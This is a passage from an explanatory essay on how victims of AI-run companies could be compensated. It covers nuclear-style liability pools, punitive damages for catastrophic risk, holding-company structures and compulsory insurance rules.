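British law also shows that a machine doesn't need to be a legal person for its victims to get paid quickly. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

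### The American nuclear scheme

Some accidents would be too large for any ordinary policy. The United States has dealt with this problem at nuclear power stations since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines several layers of money with a cap on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current amounts:

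1. **The site's own insurance.** The owner of each site buys $500 million of private cover, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
2. **A charge on every reactor.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million for each one, wherever the accident happened. That adds about $15 billion, and a possible 5 per cent surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
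3. **Congress.** The industry's liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

After a severe release of radiation, the owners must give up most of their legal defences. The scheme has worked well for modest accidents. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet used up the first layer.

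A nuclear disaster could do more damage than the industry's liability cap covers. The accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for damage above it.

The scheme is also better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share of the second layer as every other owner, about one ninety-fifth. The owner has other reasons to be careful, because an accident would destroy its reactor and a strict regulator oversees it. A government that copied the scheme for AI without the regulator would lose much of the protection against accidents.

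Most AI entities might not have the money to pay a charge imposed after an accident, so it would make more sense to charge developers. If ten large developers each promised up to $5 billion, up to $50 billion would be available to victims. This pool would also cope better with a shared defect than a pool of deployers that all use the same model, because the defect would normally affect only one of the ten developers. But somebody would have to decide what a developer of free models should pay, and how to collect from a developer in another country.

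### Charging for disasters before they happen

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to deter disasters that no developer could pay for. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed the same danger, so the developer would pay for the risk of disaster while it still had the money.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but a developer with $131 billion would expect to pay only $13 million of it, because it can't pay more than it has. The same flaw also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. If a court added $8.7 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay another $87 million a year. That would cover the rest of the expected harm from the disaster and give the developer the right incentive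 to fix the flaw.

Weil's proposal only works if the defendant can pay $8.7 billion. An AI entity with $1 million would go bankrupt over a $10 million accident, so the punitive damages would add nothing. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would help if insurers were willing to cover such awards. The proposal therefore depends on keeping wealthy developers liable.

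The most practical objection is that a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award should be about $870 million. Experts' estimates of the risks of advanced AI differ by much more than a factor of ten.

Weil's approach would also need a major change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's loss will be constitutional. The award in the example is 870 times the loss.

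Developers could also fix the wrong thing. A safeguard that stopped the small accidents but not the disaster would save the developer $87 million a year in punitive damages and leave society nearly as exposed as before. Weil would adjust the award for how closely the two risks move together, but a court would have to estimate that too. A disaster may also come without a smaller accident first, in which case there would be no earlier lawsuit in which to award the damages.

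### A holding company: another payer or another shield?

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure that European company law already permits. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and sign contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own and direct the operating company, and could veto its decisions and shut it down. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

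Brensing calls the holding company the "bearer of ultimate legal liability" and says the structure is not a liability shield. But a parent company doesn't ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts, and Brensing relies on veil piercing to reach the people at the top.

Suppose the operating company has £1 million, the holding company has £3 million and the human controller has a house. If a fire causes £10 million of damage, the neighbours can take the operating company's £1 million. To get any of the holding company's £3 million, they have to prove abuse or carelessness, unless the holding company has guaranteed the debt. To reach the house, they have to get past the holding company as well, so this structure gives the controller extra protection.

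Its other safeguards include secure records of decisions, yearly audits and rules for an emergency shutdown, which could help a victim prove what went wrong. The veto could also support a claim that the holding company was itself careless, like the Zambian villagers' claim against Vedanta. But the safeguards don't include minimum capital or insurance, and the operating company must give away half its profits, partly to fund campaigns for the recognition of AI.

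Victims would have a real second payer if an extra clause made the holding company guarantee everything the operating company owed, and if the holding company had the money or insurance to honour that guarantee. Shavell's analysis suggests that this would also reduce accidents, because a parent company that can observe its subsidiary's care will insist on more of it. Here the holding company has the records to observe that care and the power to insist on more.

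### What evidence would settle it

A government could phase in compulsory insurance for AI-run companies by assigning each one a renewal month, as Texas did with bonds. Researchers could then compare accidents at insured companies with those at similar companies not yet required to insure. If accidents fell, researchers should check whether the remaining companies had become more careful or the worst ones had closed.

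Insurers' prices would give an early indication of whether compulsory insurance prevents accidents. If companies that test and limit their agents pay much lower premiums than those that don't, insurers can tell which companies are careful, and compulsory insurance should reduce accidents. If everyone in the same trade pays about the same, it will compensate victims but do little else. If insurers refuse to sell at all, the requirement bans the agents in practice, and a legislature should decide openly whether it wants that.

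### Rules that each side could accept

For an AI-run company with human owners, five rules would meet most of the objections:

1. Developers and deployers stay as liable as they are now, and any fault of the AI counts as theirs.
2. The company insures against harm to strangers. The policy can't exclude AI, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.
3. The required cover rises with costs, and the law sets it for all companies under the same control together.
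4. A known person really controls the company and can stop its AI.
5. A levy pays for a fund that compensates victims of uninsured and untraceable agents.

Milei's investors would keep their limited liability. If Milei is right that AI-run firms will be more cautious than human-run ones, the AI-run firms should eventually pay low premiums. He might still reject the package because he has promised not to regulate AI. But Bullrich's amendment already moves towards the fourth rule, which is Hoel and Aguirre's main demand. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would have little reason to object, since the company is an ordinary legal person and people remain responsible for it.

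The proposal by Leibo and colleagues would need one more rule that lets courts freeze an ownerless agent's money and use it to pay the agent's victims. Opponents of AI personhood could accept this rule if the agent gained no other rights.

No such compromise exists for a memberless company run entirely by software, because critics insist on a responsible human and such a company is designed not to have one. Insurance would make it less dangerous to others, but Hoel and Aguirre would still have no one to hold to account.

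An AI system with £10 million of insurance would satisfy the cyclist's lawyer, but these rules also wouldn't resolve Hoel's disagreement with Salib and Goldstein about whether AI systems should have property to spend on their own goals.

No one has identified a way to pay for a $1 trillion AI disaster. A government can cap liability and promise to consider paying the rest, as the United States does for nuclear power, or it can regulate AI to make such a disaster less likely. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has ruled out regulation, and his critics won't accept limited liability without it.
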